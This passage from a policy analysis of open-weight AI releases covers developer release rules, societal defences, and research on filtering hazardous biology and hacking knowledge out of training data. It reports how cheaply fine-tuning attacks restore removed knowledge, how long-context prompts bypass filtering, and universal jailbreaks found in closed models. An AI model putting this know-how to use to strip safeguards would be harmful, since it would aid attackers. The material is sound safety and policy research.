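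DeepSeek can argue that it has become more open about risk. In 2025, Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, described reports that the company had assessed the dangers of its models and kept the results private. They wrote that Beijing's caution leads Chinese companies to keep such information confidential. DeepSeek has since published its criteria and promised a summary of results with each release. It also commissioned the Concordia AI evaluation, which was unflattering.

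DeepSeek could go further without giving the decision to a government. Universities that do risky biological research have a similar conflict of interest, and US federal guidelines on recombinant DNA research have long required their biosafety committees to include at least two members with no other connection to the institution. DeepSeek could similarly give outside experts permanent seats and votes, and let them publish a dissent. This would be a much stronger check than an invitation the company can choose not to send.

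### Companies with other rules, or none

The argument for published release rules applies only to companies that publish them. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 when SaferAI tested it. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reported that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. It also reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks that SaferAI set. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

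Users can train refusals away, so the contrast matters mainly for people who lack the skill to do so. The missing framework is the bigger problem for the case for letting developers decide. Outsiders could measure what the model did but had no published standard for judging Z.ai's decision to release it.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 against an intruder, defends openness by arguing that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated. Closed models also have weak safeguards. The research group FAR.AI found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", prompting tricks that work on many kinds of forbidden request, in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, though the two companies can at least patch those models.

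Differences between companies matter more when a single mistake is permanent. Imagine that ten developers each finish a model with the same hidden danger, and that each has a 5% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

A single approver that applied the same tests to all ten models would probably miss the danger in all of them or in none, so the chance of a dangerous release would stay closer to 5%. But excess caution would do more harm in a single approver, which could wrongly keep ten harmless models from the public, while a cautious developer would withhold only one. Separate decisions therefore suit ordinary models better than models that could cause a catastrophe.

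Developers' release practices may become more alike over time. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for safety work. In December 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax said it had restricted some abilities in the public version of its new model, M4. In the company's tests, M4 had broken published encryption schemes and combined software flaws to attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, adds that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly announced new restrictions on misuse. Liu Wei, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the newspaper that the companies were raising their thresholds for frontier models without abandoning open source.

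These steps are voluntary and most are only months old, but they show that companies can tighten their practice without waiting for a law. It is unknown whether they would keep to the tighter practice if a competitor gained a large market by publishing everything.

### What happens when an open developer catches up

DeepSeek's rules set a conditional limit on how capable its open models can be. If the company catches up with the best closed models in any risk area and cannot find a safety margin, it has to keep the weights on its servers. ChinaTechNews points out that users abroad could then run only older or less risky models themselves, and would have to use DeepSeek's hosted service for the best one.

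MiniMax has already moved partly in this direction. It will provide M4's restricted abilities to a limited set of "compliant domestic research institutions", which excludes every foreign hospital, bank and university that might want them for defence. MiniMax made that choice without needing a regulator's power. A developer that sets its own release rules also decides who gets access to what it withholds, and few developers have models this capable.

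## The case for publishing weights and strengthening defences in society

Other researchers would spend less effort on controlling models and more on protecting whatever misuse would damage, such as hospital networks or people's health. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want governments to build resilience, meaning society's capacity to deal with harm. They also cautiously favour open model releases, because these give defenders useful tools.

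Some advocates of stronger defences would still keep some models unpublished. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) treats such defences as a complement to controls on models. But a published model can do less harm in a well-defended society, so better defences make more models safe to publish.

### Why look beyond the model?

Suppose an attacker tries to break into a company's network with a phishing email, a message that tricks an employee into giving away a password. The attacker asks a model to summarise some social media profiles and then to write a friendly, persuasive email. A marketing team might make the same requests. Only the attacker's plan makes them harmful, and the model has no access to that plan. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safeguards inside models will either block a lot of useful work or miss attackers who split up their requests.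 A spam filter or a browser warning works regardless of who wrote the email or which model they used.

This argument is weaker when the purpose is clear from the request, as it was in the chikungunya application. Even then, a safeguard has drawbacks for legitimate users. Bernardi and colleagues point out that removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder a bioterrorist but would also hinder students and scientists who fight diseases.

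*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) compared general-purpose models to computers and pens, which nobody can make impossible to misuse. Howard proposed regulating risky uses and securing sensitive equipment. If someone could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a dangerous pathogen, for example, securing all those printers would be a big job, but much smaller than restricting all the world's computers. He also thought society had plenty of time, and cited an estimate that the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 was below 1%. The jump in hacking ability in 2026 makes this part of his case hard to rely on.

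Controls on models also become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. According to Bernardi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company said it could match the performance for a tenth of that. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks a permanent ban on a fixed level of AI ability would likewise require watching more and more people.

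Bernardi and colleagues divide society's defences into three kinds, according to when they take effect. With a cyberattack on a hospital, avoidance makes people less likely to attempt it, for instance because countries cooperate to prosecute hackers. Defence makes the attempt fail, for instance because the hospital has repaired its software. Remedy limits the damage after a successful attack, through measures such as backup power and rehearsed plans for restoring systems.

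### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time available for building such defences an "adaptation buffer". It starts when a leading developer's model shows, or clearly will soon have, a dangerous ability, and ends when that ability becomes widely available. In between, defenders know roughly what is coming and can prepare. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the ability's spread, or by recognising earlier that a developer will soon reach it. Toner supports limited delays for this reason, but opposes permanent restrictions.

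For hacking, the buffer can reasonably be dated from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the four-to-seven-month gap that AISI measured also applied to Mythos, the buffer ended between August and November. For biology, Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Open models have since come within months of the best closed ones on some biology tests, so that buffer has probably ended too.

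Defenders get a buffer only if the first developer to reach an ability keeps the weights private for a while. If that developer publishes immediately, attackers get the ability at the same time as defenders. *Monday AI Radar 21*, a newsletter, includes an estimate that publishing Mythos's weights in February 2026 would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a guess, but some supporters of open models share the concern. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* criticises earlier alarms about open models but concedes that an open model at Mythos's level is a harder case.

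The resilience argument is therefore strongest for open models that are behind the best closed ones, as most are. It gives much less support to publishing the first model of its kind.

### Finding, patching and installing

Software is the clearest example of how defenders can use a buffer. They search a program for flaws, its maintainers write a patch that removes them, and everyone who runs the program installs the patch. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and then fixed them. Schneier (2026) observes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that those flaws will never again be available to attackers.

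Users benefit only when they install the patch. Suppose attackers get a comparable open model six months after a closed one appears, and defenders spend three of those months finding the flaws and writing the patches. That leaves three months to install them. A cloud company that patches half of its remaining vulnerable machines every month would still have an eighth exposed when attackers get the model. A hospital group that takes six months to patch half of its machines would still have 71% exposed.

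If the buffer lasted a year, the hospital group's figure would fall to 35%. To reach 35% in six months, the group would have to install patches three times as fast. In this example, the defenders furthest behind would gain a lot from a delay, which is a reason to combine stronger defences with some restraint in releasing weights.

A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to break in. A model that is good only at building exploits could still use a new patch to build an attack on anyone who has not installed it.

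Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reviewed the months since April and concluded that defenders have so far got faster at finding flaws but not at fixing them. If a model finds 1,000 flaws a month and the maintainers can repair 300, the backlog grows by 700 a month, and an attacker's model may find the same flaws. zkSecurity, a firm that audits cryptographic software, thinks most attackers adapt faster than most defenders. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of threats. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought they could keep such abilities from attackers.

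Kapoor and Narayanan reply that computer security has survived something similar. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, written after the release of Mythos Preview, they discuss fuzzers, which feed huge numbers of unusual inputs to other software until something breaks. Fuzzers have long been able to find flaws on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. Defenders had better access to their own systems and more money for testing than attackers did, so fuzzers became mainly a tool for defence. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful and that teenagers could once bring down major websites. They also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

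Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more optimistic about the long run and, according to MEXC, sees attackers' present advantage as temporary. In May 2026 he argued that AI would make formal verification much more practical, as Bankless reported. Formal verification means writing a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification and having a computer check the proof. Buterin would verify a small core that handles the most sensitive operations and run everything else in sandboxes with few permissions.

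If Buterin is right, defenders could prevent whole classes of flaws instead of patching them one by one. But a proof covers only the properties that someone specified, and hospitals will go on using unverified software for years. Attackers can also use routes that better code doesn't close. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that at least one in five cyber incidents in the previous year targeted a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. Only about a quarter of those attacks exploited a software vulnerability, so patches would not have stopped the rest.

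### Does biology have an equivalent of a patch?

Screening orders for synthetic DNA comes closest. A customer sends a company a sequence of letters representing the building blocks of DNA, and the company makes the molecule. Before making it, the company can compare the sequence with a database of dangerous ones. If there is a match, staff can ask who the customer is and why they need the DNA, and refuse the order if the answers are unsatisfactory.

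During a buffer, governments could require every supplier to screen and could extend the checks to benchtop printers. Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to expose gaps in the system. If the experts got a disguised sequence past the checks, companies could update their software.

Screening DNA orders depends on almost every supplier taking part, whereas a software patch protects the computers that have it even if others don't. If 19 out of 20 DNA companies screen their orders, an attacker can buy from the twentieth. An attacker who doesn't know which company that is can try them all, unless the companies report suspicious orders and someone acts on the reports. If the first refusal led to an arrest, an attacker choosing at random would succeed only 5% of the time. Moving the defence away from the model therefore still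 requires rules that everyone has to follow.

If an engineered virus spreads despite these checks, the closest thing to a patch is a vaccine, but vaccines are slow. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Western countries began mass vaccination that December. Toner suggests measures that defenders can prepare before they know which pathogen they will face, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and better disease monitoring.

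Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagines how such measures could work together in 2042. Buildings filter their air, pocket devices detect a new virus, and most people who get a warning wear masks or stay at home without being ordered to. The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If air filters halve transmission, the number falls to 1.5. If there are no filters but 60% of infected people notice in time and infect nobody, it falls to 1.2. The outbreak still grows in both cases, but the two measures together reduce the number to 0.6, and the outbreak shrinks.

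Few buildings have this equipment and few people carry it, and installing it would take far longer than the buffers seen so far. Buterin found the most compelling criticism of his approach to be that society may not have time to build these defences if very powerful AI is only a few years away. As a centralised fallback, if liability rules proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. In one version, industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that lets the hardware run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies.

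Defenders are in a weaker position in biology than in software. They can build useful barriers, but they can't repair people's bodies the way Mozilla repaired Firefox, and a failure could kill many more people. Lawfare warned in July 2026 that some of the dangerous abilities developers expect next may be harder to deal with than those of Mythos.

### Do defenders need closed models first?

A buffer is most useful if defenders can work with the new model before attackers get anything similar. The trusted defenders who got Mythos Preview were a few major technology companies, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Those companies maintain software that billions of people use, so giving them early access can protect many others. But the model's developer has to decide who qualifies and may leave out important defenders. Axios (2026) reported that the National Security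 Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had access while CISA, the federal agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, did not.

Access to a closed model can also disappear. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the White House imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable on 12 June 2026 that applied to all foreign nationals. Complying was so complicated that Anthropic withdrew both models entirely, and officials did not lift the restrictions until the end of the month. Defenders who had built their work around the models lost access to them, but could have kept using them if they had been able to download the weights.

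Supporters of open weights also argue that defenders can achieve a lot with weaker models. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, points to researchers who used a mid-tier open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in Google Chrome. They built a "harness" for the model, software that coordinates several copies and gives them tools. The security company Aisle combines closed models with open ones that it has trained on its own expertise. Its founder told Axios that its system finds bugs at a fraction of the cost of the brute-force methods used with frontier models.

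These results also apply to attackers, who can build harnesses too. If a better harness lets an already published model find flaws in Chrome, the ability can spread without a new release and with no buffer. Toner lists this among the developments that could make her strategy fail.

Early access to closed models therefore seems valuable but not essential. It matters most for an ability that no open model yet has, even with a good harness. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that defenders need capable models to build defences, but that every expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse the models.

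### Who would do the work?

A rule about publishing weights affects a few dozen developers, while stronger defences require action by hospitals, water companies, DNA suppliers and many others. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after the dangers were widely understood. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at the ordinary legislation, funding and coordination that resilience requires. They think this is one reason officials are tempted to restrict models instead.

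Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give every owner a reason to improve security without requiring officials to inspect each machine. It would work better for a large cloud company than for a village water utility, which may have neither security staff nor enough money to pay damages. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* proposes direct help for such organisations, including free open-source tools, technical expertise and public funds. Such help seems more realistic for defenders who already know they are vulnerable but can't afford to do much about it.

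### Public money for safer open models

Governments could also try to change which open models people use. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that an American ban would leave the rest of the world using Chinese models, which might be more dangerous. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a similar point about rules that penalise open models. Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open models that are good enough for people to choose them.

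The main tool would be an advance market commitment. The government would publish criteria for performance and safety and promise a fixed payment to any American developer whose open-weight model met them. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the company.

Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop, and the company expects to earn only $1.5 billion because anyone can run the weights without paying. If the model has a 60% chance of meeting the criteria, the promised payment must exceed about $830 million for the company to expect a profit. Hedlin thinks the whole programme would need tens of billions of dollars.

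He also wants government agencies to prefer secure American open models where they need to customise a model or run it themselves. Finally, he suggests leading closed developers sell distillation rights, so that American open-weight companies could legally train on their models' answers. This would make good open models cheaper to build, but the contracts would have to exclude answers that teach dangerous skills.

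A safer alternative could attract businesses, universities and governments, and other developers could copy its safety methods. Hedlin also expects it to make an agreement between the United States and China easier, since each country would be limiting its own models. It would do less to stop a determined attacker, who could still download the most dangerous model available.

The programme's value also depends on what the government pays for. The criteria would have to include worst-case fine-tuning tests, because counting refusals would not be enough. Developers would need a way to pass these tests without making their models much less useful.

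## Whether dangerous knowledge can be left out by filtering training data

A developer that wants its open model to pass a worst-case fine-tuning test can try leaving the dangerous subject out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper, Stella Biderman and colleagues argue for this approach. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, where anyone with a copy can recover it. A model trained without material on enhancing viruses has little of that knowledge to recover, so it should need less guarding after release.

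*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether filtering training data can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Most of its authors work at AISI and the others at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. EleutherAI's blog post of the same name argues for filtering before training because suppressing knowledge afterwards could plausibly work only where people reach the model through a service that the developer monitors.

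### What the filter removed

A language model's training text contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so O'Brien and colleagues filtered them in two stages. They first used a language model to compile a list of terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then selected which of the rest to keep.

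In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and threw out everything the list had caught, about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the text for the final stage of training. In a looser version, they used the classifier on the final-stage text and removed about 5% of those documents. Running the classifier took only 0.83% as much computing as training a model.

They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the unfiltered text for comparison. These models are small (Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights), and the researchers did not try to make them competitive with others of their size.

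O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as bioweapons and the genetic engineering of viruses. A model that answers them correctly probably also contains more sensitive knowledge, though the answers themselves are not dangerous. Always picking the longest of the four options gets 46% of the questions right. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version that gives the model each option separately.

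On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, but showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues next attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous biology documents for about 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights), using 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best of those safeguards.

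Filtering also kept working after fine-tuning that wasn't meant to undo it. When the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might when adapting a model to its own documents, the filtered models learned nothing more about biothreats. Circuit breaking, a leading alternative that uses extra training to scramble a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text, quickly stopped working after the same fine-tuning.

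The attack needed little computing, though. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the total is

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A modern AI chip can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so one chip would finish in under nine hours. This fits the researchers' record of about 17 hours on two chips for all four attacks together. The model's original training took about 1,800 times as much computing.

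*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one such attack at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues present 10,000 steps as the amount of fine-tuning their models resist, while Maiwald and colleagues treat it as the most an attacker would need to recover the lost performance. Either way, an attacker who can pay for 10,000 steps can probably pay for 20,000, as O'Brien and colleagues accept.

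The attack would cost more on a bigger model, but not prohibitively more. K3 uses about 104 billion weights for each token, 15 times as many as these models have, so training on 300 million tokens would take about 130 chip-hours and cost around $650 at the same rental price. The attacker would also need enough chips to hold the whole model in memory, and a larger model might need more tokens.

Computing is therefore not the main obstacle. The attacker also needs suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues think may be the bottleneck. They suggest that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, hundreds of times the price of the computing. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and WMDP is fairly harmless by design. A collection that taught people how to make a weapon would be harder to assemble, because someone would have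 to find the right papers, recognise their errors and fill in the steps that scientists leave out.

People who can assemble the missing data and retrain the model on it already know much of what the model would tell them. Filtering therefore gives the most protection against novices, who can't assemble the data or judge whether the retrained model is right. But if even one expert uploads retrained weights, every novice can download them, and the difficulty of retraining no longer stops them.

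As a more aggressive defence, O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with false information. They mixed the results into the training text, hoping this would make the model harder to retrain than filtering alone would. It worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions. The researchers suspect that even the false documents made the models more familiar with the subject and helped them guess.

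### When the knowledge is in the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 more questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about biology that was missing from their training data. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with passages in the prompt.

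The authors note that anyone who can find the passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is right for a question with a one-line answer, but a novice who has to work through 50 technical papers would get far more from a model that can explain them, compare their methods and point out what applies.

Newer models can also accept many documents at once. K3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens, enough for roughly 160 of the hazardous documents, which average about 6,200 tokens each. An attacker would still have to choose the right ones, whereas the test supplied the relevant passage every time.

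A capable model might work out the missing knowledge for itself. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the reply that leaving the knowledge out would still help, since the model would have to take in millions of tokens of virology that it could otherwise have known from the start. This would slow an attacker down and make each attempt more expensive, but it would not stop one who has plenty of time and a model that can search the internet.

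### Filters make mistakes

Anthropic got a much smaller effect when it tried filtering. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored every training document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed those above a threshold and trained a model on the remainder. Its accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

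(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%.

Chen and colleagues' model showed no significant loss on general knowledge, programming or ordinary prose. They chose their filtering threshold to avoid such losses, while O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. This may explain part of the difference in results, though the studies also used different models and questions. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the dangerous knowledge their model had lost.

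Chen and colleagues found that a filter can do well in tests and still fail in training. They compared six kinds of classifier, and the most accurate on artificial test documents was a large language model given written instructions. But when they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. A developer can therefore be sure that a filter works only after training a model on the filtered text, and at the largest scale that experiment costs as much as training the product.

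Small error rates also matter in a very large collection. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. If a collection held 100,000 hazardous documents, this filter would miss 2,000 of them and remove about 125,000 harmless ones. Larger models also learn more from each example, so a future model could learn more from the 2,000 missed documents than a small model would today.

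Filtering could discard less harmless text by removing words instead of whole documents, since a long article might contain only one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. This suppressed medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities. The method also worked better on larger models. The largest would have needed 7,000 times as much computing to reach a given level of medical ability with filtered text as with unfiltered text.

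### Confining the knowledge to parts that a developer can delete

Other methods train the model on the dangerous text but control where in the network the knowledge is stored. The developer sets aside a small part of the network and trains it on, for example, virology papers, while limiting how much they change the rest. After training, the developer deletes the small part. Amodei pointed to this research in his July statement, and Anthropic describes control over what a model knows as a more robust protection than refusals and filters.

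These methods are attractive mainly because they tolerate labelling errors. A virology paper that the classifier misses still tends to change the part of the network that already deals with virology, so the developer removes much of what the paper teaches by deleting that part. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. Ordinary filtering became less effective quickly once a few Spanish stories slipped through, while their method weakened more slowly.

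They also trained a model on Wikipedia and deleted its knowledge of biology. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore it. The figure was the same for a strict filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and 85 million for a filter that dropped only biology. When a standard method was used to erase the knowledge from a finished model, 13 million tokens were enough. Deletion was about as durable as filtering against a deliberate attack, but it slowed learning on other subjects by about 6%.

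In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) confined four subjects to separate modules within one model: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. A developer could keep or delete any combination of modules. Across models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. However, their durability test was mild, using about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, around one six-hundredth of the number in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect a stronger attack to recover part of the knowledge, as it would from a filtered model.

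A developer of open weights would have to delete the module before publishing, because anyone with the file could easily turn a switched-off module back on. The developer could keep the full version on its own servers for virologists it had vetted. Filtering would require a separate training run for each version, whereas a single run with modules produces them all. Roland and colleagues estimate a fivefold saving for five versions. This would make it cheaper for developers to keep dangerous abilities out of public weights, and they would also decide which virologists could use the full version.

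Their method needs modules from the start of training, so it cannot help with existing models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a variant for networks like K3's, which have separate blocks of weights called "experts". Further training moves hazardous knowledge into designated experts while most of the shared network stays frozen. The developer can then remove those experts.

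### Virus data in biological models

Developers of specialised biological models have already filtered the training data of models whose weights they published. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text, and scientists use them to predict what a mutation will do or to design new molecules. Most are small, and their developers usually publish the weights.

Evo 2's developers trained the genome model without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open's developers left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data. Biological sequences should be easier to filter than web text because public databases label them by species.

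Maiwald and colleagues describe an attempt by Black and colleagues to restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out of Evo 2. Fine-tuning on the excluded genomes improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities, but nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability came back. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) proposes a broader set of tests for models like Evo 2, covering new viral sequences, the effects of mutations and virulence. Some of the tests examine the model's internal activity as well as its output, since a model may hold useful information that does not appear in its output.

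Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom also work at AISI, solved the comparison problem by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same protein model, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. One test measured how closely a model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. At the largest size, filtering out viral proteins lowered the average score by 0.124 on viral proteins and left it almost unchanged on others.

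The loss differed greatly between virus families. Most of the average loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the score fell by 0.342. In the family that includes influenza, the score fell by only 0.018, so on that test the filter removed hardly any knowledge relevant to a flu pandemic.

The loss was also cheap to reverse. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences brought the largest model back to the level of its unfiltered counterpart for $47 to $79 of computing, or 12 to 20 hours on one chip. That is 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ operations, close to the amount used in the attack on the text models. But most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases, so the bottleneck that O'Brien and colleagues hope for is missing. An attacker would need some skill in machine learning but no rare documents.

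Recovery cost more for larger models, increasing roughly three to six times as model size increased 4.6 times, from 650 million to 3 billion weights. If the cost kept growing in proportion to size, a model with 300 billion weights would cost $5,000 to $8,000 to restore. This is a crude extrapolation from a few small models, but it gives no reason to expect that size alone will protect a filtered model from a serious attacker.

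Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not enough on its own, and that developers or governments may also have to restrict access to the models or to the data that would restore what filtering removed. They see some promise in restricting data, because a model deprived of data on one viral family did not easily make up for it by learning from others. These tests measured general skill with viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how much a change in the scores changes the risk of an attack.

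However, the protein models could make up for some of the missing data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, it made up 63% of its original deficit on viral proteins. The same chemistry governs all proteins, so a model can learn something about viral proteins from non-viral ones. This kind of transfer is a much bigger problem for a filter meant to remove hacking knowledge.

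### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Moonshot published the clearest example in October 2026, with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training text and to security exercises among the tasks the model practised by trial and error. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming material.

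It then compared the released model with a version trained on the unfiltered data. In each task of its in-house test, the model gets a program's source code, a short hint and a compiled copy, and has to make the program run code an attacker chooses. The tasks use real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers use. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%.

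K3 had scored 33.3% on the same test, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The score would have risen by 57.2 points without the removals, so they prevented only a sixth of the improvement. The released model fails on 19% of tasks, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5%, but an attacker with many possible targets can put up with failures.

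Moonshot wanted only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). The company told users that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash also scored higher, at 85.7%. The removals may have kept K3.1 Pro below these rivals, but they left it far more capable than the model Moonshot had published three months earlier.

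Filtering could achieve more against hacking than the experiment shows. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, as Kimi's launch post explains, so it kept everything K3 had learned from its original training data. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their text from the start. To do the same, Moonshot would have had to train a new model from scratch, which would have been far more expensive but might have produced a larger drop.

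Even so, there are good reasons to expect filtering to work better on specialised facts than on skills. One WMDP question is about which mutations appeared when researchers made a strain of bird flu spread through the air between mammals. The answer is in a small number of papers, and a model can't work it out from biology textbooks because it depends on what happened in particular experiments. If the filter removes those papers, the model won't learn the answer.

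Hacking has no comparable set of papers. A programmer whose software crashes may trace the problem to a line that writes data past the end of the memory reserved for it. An attacker looks for the same kind of line, then works out how to make the extra data do something useful. To find it, both have to read unfamiliar code, understand how the computer manages memory and test guesses. Manuals, bug reports and ordinary programming exercises teach these skills. A filter can remove articles about attacks, but removing everything that helps an attacker would make the model bad at programming, which is the main thing many customers want from it.

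Models can also learn to hack through practice, without reading about it. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that improved K3.1 Pro, a model attempts a task, gets a score and adjusts. Code suits this training because a computer can check the result within seconds. A model that has practised fixing thousands of programs has learned much of what it needs to attack one. Feedback in virology is far slower because someone has to grow the virus.

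The difference between facts and skills is one of degree. WMDP mainly tests what a model has memorised, but a person trying to make a weapon would also need help with planning, troubleshooting failed experiments and judging conflicting results. That help depends on general reasoning, so filtering probably suppresses it less than it suppresses facts. As models get better at designing experiments, biological misuse may come to rely more on general skills, as hacking does, and filtering would then do less to prevent it.

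Filtering seems to work worst at preventing harmful behaviour. Other groups have tried to make models safer by removing toxic and other harmful text from the training data, but some of the resulting models were easier to trick than models trained on everything. O'Brien and colleagues, who discuss these attempts, suggest that producing abuse or going along with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from almost any text. A model may even need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

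### How little developers disclose

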